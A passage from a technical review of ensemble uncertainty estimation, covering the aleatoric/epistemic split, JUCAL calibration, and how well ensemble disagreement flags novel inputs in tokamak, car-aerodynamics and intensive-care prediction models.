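Ambiguous questions can also push uncertainty down. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that when a question is underspecified, language models can settle on one interpretation and answer it with apparent confidence. Repeated answers then agree, so uncertainty scores based on agreement are misleadingly low. When a clear question had several valid answers, by contrast, the uncertainty of correct answers rose. This difference may help explain why the scores held up slightly better on AmbigQA*. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced the original version of the other dataset, also found a smaller drop on AmbigQA. It attributes this to most AmbigQA questions calling for a single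 answer once their meaning is clear.

### What the correlations show

Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty "cannot be split exactly". They rely partly on the correlations from ImageNet. Since critics might attribute these to approximation errors, they also make two theoretical arguments: noise and missing knowledge interact even in a linear regression, and someone who does not know the right answer to a question also does not know how noisy the answers are.

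The scores could be highly correlated because the concepts are inseparable, because the estimators are poor, or because noise and novelty occur together in the data.

Some of the 0.78 correlation arises because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a network has less to learn from where labels are noisy. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation by comparing annotator disagreement with a separate measure of the networks' epistemic uncertainty, and found at most 0.45, well below 0.78. The real figure could be higher, because a handful of annotators gives only a rough measure of ambiguity, and random error in a measurement weakens its correlation with anything else. If annotator disagreement had a correlation of 0.6 with true ambiguity, an observed 0.45 would correspond to a real correlation of about 0.75.

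They also found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of a single network and a score that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. The second score was the best detector of damaged images and was uncorrelated with annotator disagreement, so some scores can distinguish novelty from noise on ImageNet. However, this detector had been trained on examples of the same damage at the same severity, and it was no longer the best at the next severity level. A similar feature-density method trained without such examples was the worst detector, with an AUROC of 67.5%.

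A simple calculation suggests that the concepts can come apart even when the estimates do not. Suppose each input has its own n training labels, and a model estimates the probability p of class A by counting them. The variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n. Jain and Bates's approximation, MI ≈ V / (2p(1 − p)), then gives

MI ≈ 1 / (2n).

With 100 labels, changing p from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves MI at 0.005 but lowers average entropy from 0.69 to 0.32. This matches the usual interpretation, since MI depends only on the amount of data and average entropy depends almost entirely on the noise.

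An ensemble of networks need not behave like this. Suppose the members' logits in favour of A have the same standard deviation s on every input. The softmax compresses differences between large logits, so V is about [p(1 − p)s]², and

MI ≈ p(1 − p)s² / 2.

MI is now highest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1, exactly as entropy does. Two members with logits of 0.5 and −0.5 have an average entropy of 0.663 and an MI of 0.030. If their logits are 4.5 and 3.5, equally far apart, the figures are 0.096 and 0.002. The two scores would then rank all inputs almost identically, although neither the data nor the concepts require it. (This adds to the limits that Christensen and colleagues found on the combinations a small ensemble can produce.)

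The theoretical points are weaker than the conclusion drawn from them. In a regression that averages n measurements with noise variance σ², the estimate has a variance of σ²/n, so noisier data do leave more uncertainty about the average. But the total variance for a new measurement is still a plain sum, σ² + σ²/n. The other point is sound and matters for detection. On an OOD input, the members have no data from which to learn the noise, so their average entropy there is partly a guess. That is a reason to distrust any estimate of the split on unfamiliar inputs, and it would hold even if the split were perfectly well defined. (The disputes over definitions are a separate reason for doubt.)

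Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the two terms are still useful, for instance in choosing training data, as long as authors say what they mean by them.

### Calibrating the two parts separately

If the estimators are at fault, adjusting them might help. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, propose a correction for ensembles that have already finished training. Ordinary temperature scaling has a single setting, so it raises or lowers uncertainty everywhere at once. JUCAL has two. If fₘ is the vector of logits from member m and f̄ is the members' average, the new prediction of member m is

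softmax( [f̄ + c₂(fₘ − f̄)] / c₁ ).

The constant c₁ is a temperature, which mainly changes how uncertain each member is. The constant c₂ scales the differences between members. Heiss and colleagues choose the pair that gives the averaged prediction the lowest log loss on held-out labelled data.

Suppose two members give class A logits of 4.1 and 3.9 on a familiar input, and 6 and 2 on an unfamiliar one. Setting c₁ to 1 and c₂ to 5 changes the familiar input's logits to 4.5 and 3.5, which lowers the averaged probability only from 0.982 to 0.980. The same setting changes the unfamiliar input's logits to 14 and −6, which lowers the averaged probability from 0.94 to 0.50.

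The main experiments used six text-classification datasets, both in full and cut to 10% of their size, with ensembles of 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models. JUCAL lowered the log loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. It also made the sets of labels needed to include the right answer with high confidence up to 20% smaller. On most datasets, five models with JUCAL did better than fifty with temperature scaling, and took about a tenth of the compute to run.

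Heiss and colleagues also checked whether more training data lowers the calibrated epistemic estimate but not the aleatoric one. With fifty models, the epistemic estimate was lower with the full training set than with 10% of it on all six datasets. With five models, this held on five of the six. The aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend. These results are encouraging, but Young's objection to such checks applies here too.

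The paper, which describes itself as preliminary, shows OOD inputs only in toy illustrations and does not compare the aleatoric estimate with annotator disagreement. MI's ability to detect OOD inputs will probably change little, because when disagreement is small, c₂ multiplies every input's MI by about c₂² and leaves their order the same. Total entropy could improve more, because a larger c₂ gives disagreement more weight in the sum. Neither score improves where the members confidently agree. If every member gives an OOD input a logit of 4, c₂ has no disagreement to scale, and the probability stays at 0.98 unless c₁ lowers it, which would also lower it for familiar inputs.

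## Disagreement as a warning in scientific and medical models

Engineers and doctors who rely on a trained model need to know which predictions to check by a slower method. Some research teams have tested whether ensemble disagreement can identify those predictions. Many of their models predict a number instead of a class, and the unfamiliar inputs are machines, designs or patients that a user might encounter in practice.

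### When the prediction is a number

For a model that predicts a number, the usual measure of disagreement is the spread, meaning the standard deviation of the members' predictions. If each member m predicts a value fₘ and a noise variance vₘ, the variance of the ensemble's combined prediction is

total variance = average of the vₘ + variance of the fₘ.

The first term corresponds to average entropy and the second to MI. If the noise variance v is the same for every input, and the members' predictions follow a normal distribution with variance s², then

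MI = ½ ln(1 + s²/v),

so MI and the spread rank inputs identically. When the training targets come from a deterministic simulation, v is zero and any disagreement at all makes MI infinite. That is a good reason to use the spread directly.

Regression outputs don't pass through a softmax, so large differences between members' predictions aren't flattened. Suppose four members multiply an input by 1, 1.2, 0.8 and 1. As the input grows from 1 to 100, the spread of their predictions grows from 0.14 to 14. If the same four numbers were logits in a two-class classifier, every member's probability would approach 1, and mutual information would fall from 0.002 to practically zero. Regression ensembles therefore avoid the saturation that hides disagreement in ReLU classifiers, but their spread still doesn't grow in directions where all the members have the same slope.

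If each member outputs a single number and no noise variance, there is no equivalent of total entropy to use as a second score, and members that agree on a wrong number get the same low disagreement score as members that agree on the right one.

### Plasma instability in tokamaks

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. A vertically stretched plasma can drift up or down into the wall, and operators want to know how fast such a drift would grow. A physics code that computes this growth rate takes about three minutes per case, far too slow for a control system. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (Kumar, Clauser and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to approximate the code's output in about 35 milliseconds. The training data came from 10,162 plasma states recorded on the Alcator C-Mod tokamak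 and 8,734 simulated scenarios for another tokamak, SPARC. The code supplied every label, so the network's error is measured against the code, not against a real plasma.

The team then trained five such networks with different random seeds and compared their spread with two other quantities.

The first was novelty, which they measured as the Mahalanobis distance of a case's input parameters from the centre of the training data. This is a distance in standard deviations that allows for correlations between parameters. Its rank correlation with the spread was 0.73, which is strong, but distance from the centre is a crude measure of novelty. With two machines in the training set, the centre may lie in a gap between two clusters, and a case there would count as familiar despite having no close neighbours.

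The second quantity, mean absolute error, was 3.1 per second in the quarter of test cases with the lowest spread and 18.3 per second in the quarter with the highest. Part of this link between spread and error may arise because both tend to be larger when growth rates are larger, and the rates range from 5 to 1,200 per second.

To turn the spread into a warning, Kumar and colleagues divided it by its average on validation data, so that a score of 1 is typical. They suggest monitoring more closely from a score of 1.5 and taking conservative control action from 2.5. They describe these thresholds as empirical.

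They also trained on C-Mod alone and tested the warning on simulated cases from SPARC, a machine outside the training data.

| Result on the same SPARC cases | Trained on C-Mod only | Trained on both machines |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (per second) | 18.7 | 8.1 |
| Mean spread (per second) | 24.3 | 7.6 |
| Share with a score above 2 | 67% | 12% |

The ensemble's spread more than tripled when SPARC was unfamiliar, which is a useful warning, but a third of the cases from this new machine still fell below the threshold. Some of those cases may have been easy to predict, because the team had picked SPARC cases whose main parameters overlapped with C-Mod's. However, the machines' walls and coils differed, and the error more than doubled on average.

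As an alarm for growth rates above 100 per second, the jointly trained network missed 5.8% of the fast-growing SPARC cases. Most of these misses had a raised spread, but 11% had a score below 1.8. So in roughly 0.6% of fast-growing cases, the network missed the fast growth and the ensemble's disagreement gave little warning. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the network cannot be the only safety barrier.

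### Why a correlation with error is not enough

Rank correlations and averages over quarters describe the bulk of a test set, and novel inputs are often a small part of it. Suppose ten of 1,000 cases are novel and have the smallest spreads but the largest errors, while the spread ranks the other 990 perfectly by error. The rank correlation between spread and error over the whole set is still 0.94, but the spread's AUROC for detecting the novel cases is 0%.

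A model can also predict an unfamiliar input well, in which case a missed warning does no harm, or predict a familiar one badly. Anyone testing the ensemble's spread therefore has to specify whether it should predict error or novelty.

### Unfamiliar car bodies

Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, measured both on the same cars. Their networks imitate airflow simulations and predict the pressure and friction at each point of a car's surface. They trained the networks only on fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail, and treated two other body styles as novel. Notchbacks, which have a separate boot, are fairly similar to fastbacks, while estate cars, which have a blunt rear, differ more.

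Each car's score was the spread among the five members' predictions, averaged over the car's surface. The team set no threshold and reported the AUROC for telling each new style from fastbacks, with 100 cars of each style. They also tested dropout and a network with a Gaussian process as its output layer. The last two columns below are for estate cars. "Growth ratio" is the relative increase in pressure uncertainty divided by the relative increase in pressure error, so a ratio of 1 would mean that both rose by the same proportion.

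| Method | AUROC, notchbacks | AUROC, estate cars | Rank correlation with local error | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 56.2% | 88.3% | 0.564 | 0.823 |
| Dropout | 45.1% | 65.0% | 0.565 | 0.869 |
| Gaussian process layer | 51.4% | 71.9% | 0.706 | 0.841 |

The ensemble was clearly the best at detecting estate cars, but it was no better than dropout, and much worse than the Gaussian process layer, at showing where on the car the predictions were wrong. A team that chose its method by how well uncertainty correlated with error would have chosen one that was worse at detecting novel inputs.

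None of the methods reliably detected notchbacks, and the ensemble's AUROC had a 95% interval of 48.0% to 64.1%, which includes chance (50%). This failure did little harm because the ensemble's pressure error was only 3.7% higher on notchbacks than on fastbacks, and its error in drag, the quantity a designer usually wants, was lower (4.3% against 5.7%).

On estate cars, the ensemble's pressure error rose by 34.6%, while its spread rose by only 10.8%. This small rise was enough to detect the estate cars well, presumably because the average spread varies little among fastbacks. But anyone who used the spread to estimate the error would have underestimated how much worse the predictions had become. Rescaling the spread cannot fix this, because it multiplies the spread on familiar and unfamiliar cars by the same factor.

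The raw spread was also far too small on familiar cars. Intervals that should have contained 95% of the true values contained 68.1%, and the team had to multiply the spread by about three to correct them. If the members' errors had been independent and centred on the truth, averaging five predictions would have left an error smaller than the spread. Instead the typical error was about three times the spread. Most of the error was therefore common to all five members, so their disagreement could not reveal it. (The simulations are deterministic, so random noise in the labels is not the explanation.)

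Tangsali and colleagues found a further problem with drag, which is calculated by adding up forces over the whole surface. When they treated the uncertainty at each point as independent, the uncertainty in drag was 15 to 22 times smaller than the spread of the drag values computed separately for each member. A member that predicts too much pressure at one point tends to do so at nearby points too, so the differences do not cancel. Even the spread across members did not consistently identify the cars with the largest drag errors.

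Their crash simulations, which they did not test with an ensemble, show the opposite case, in which familiar inputs have large errors. All seven test designs lay within the range of the training designs. In two of them, parts of the car rebounded strongly. Dropout's error on those two was 1.77 times its error on the other five, although its spread was slightly lower on those two.

### Patient records

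Medical models often predict classes, so saturation is a problem again. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) studied networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital, using the first 48 hours of measurements. They used the datasets MIMIC-III, which holds 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital, and eICU, which holds 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States.

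A patient either dies or survives, so an unfamiliar patient cannot belong to a new class, as an unfamiliar photograph can. The team instead removed one group of patients at a time from the training data and brought it back for testing. The groups were:

- newborns (in MIMIC-III only)
- patients of one sex, and white or Black patients
- elective or emergency admissions
- patients with kidney failure, epilepsy, thyroid disorders or certain kinds of hypertension.

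They tried ordinary, bootstrapped and anchored ensembles, along with dropout and other models, and scored each patient by MI, total entropy and the standard deviation of the predicted probability of death. They used AUROC to measure how well these scores detected novel patients, which again required no threshold.

Newborns were the only group in MIMIC-III that the models could distinguish from the other patients, and they also differed from the training patients on the largest share of features. For emergency admissions, detection was barely as good as chance, and the AUROC for predicting death was between 0.71 and 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for an ordinary ensemble on the usual test patients. A hospital whose model was trained without emergency admissions would have received worse predictions for them without a warning.

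The failure was only partly due to the use of ensembles. Two models that detect unusual records without using the labels also did poorly on most of the groups, though not as poorly as the ensembles. In a plot of the features, many of the excluded patients were scattered among the others, and no detector can separate two groups well when they overlap that much.

That explanation is less plausible for a second test, in which Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, as a faulty device or a typing error might. For most networks, the AUROC fell as the values became more extreme and ended well below 50%, which is worse than chance. Saturation can explain this. A network's survival predictions for familiar patients are somewhat uncertain, but an enormous input value can push every member to the same near-certain prediction, making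 the corrupted record look more familiar than a real one. Anchored ensembles mostly avoided the problem and were only slightly less accurate, but they did no better than the rest on the clinical groups.

The third test trained the models on one dataset, MIMIC-III or eICU, and used the other as the source of novel patients. The two datasets barely overlapped in a plot of their features, and the label-free models separated them best. The anchored ensemble did well when trained on MIMIC-III and tested on eICU but not the other way round, which Ulmer and colleagues take as a sign that its success was an accident of the data. Predictions of death remained accurate across the two datasets, so failing to detect the novel patients would have done little harm.

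Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, compared scores for detecting novel inputs on clinical and image data. Across their experiments, how a model produced its varied predictions mattered at least as much as the formula used to score them.

Their main proposal concerns what a warning should tell a doctor. MI is a single number, so it does not show which diagnoses the members disagree about. Toure and Stephens split it approximately into one term per class:

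C_k = V_k / (2μ_k),

where μ_k is the average probability of class k and V_k is the variance of that probability between members. These terms add up to roughly the MI, and in the tests on novel inputs their sum had the highest AUROC of the scores compared. Dividing by μ_k keeps rare diagnoses visible. If two members give a rare disease probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, its term is 0.0067, while probabilities of 0.48 and 0.52 for a common one give 0.0004, although the variance is the same.

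They tested the idea on retinal photographs from people with diabetes, using a Bayesian network with 30 sampled predictions per image. They aimed to catch errors on ordinary test images rather than to detect novel images. If a model refers its most uncertain cases to a specialist, few of the cases it keeps should be serious disease that it has graded as mild or healthy. Choosing referrals by the terms for the serious grades lowered their measure of this risk by 34.7% compared with choosing them by MI.
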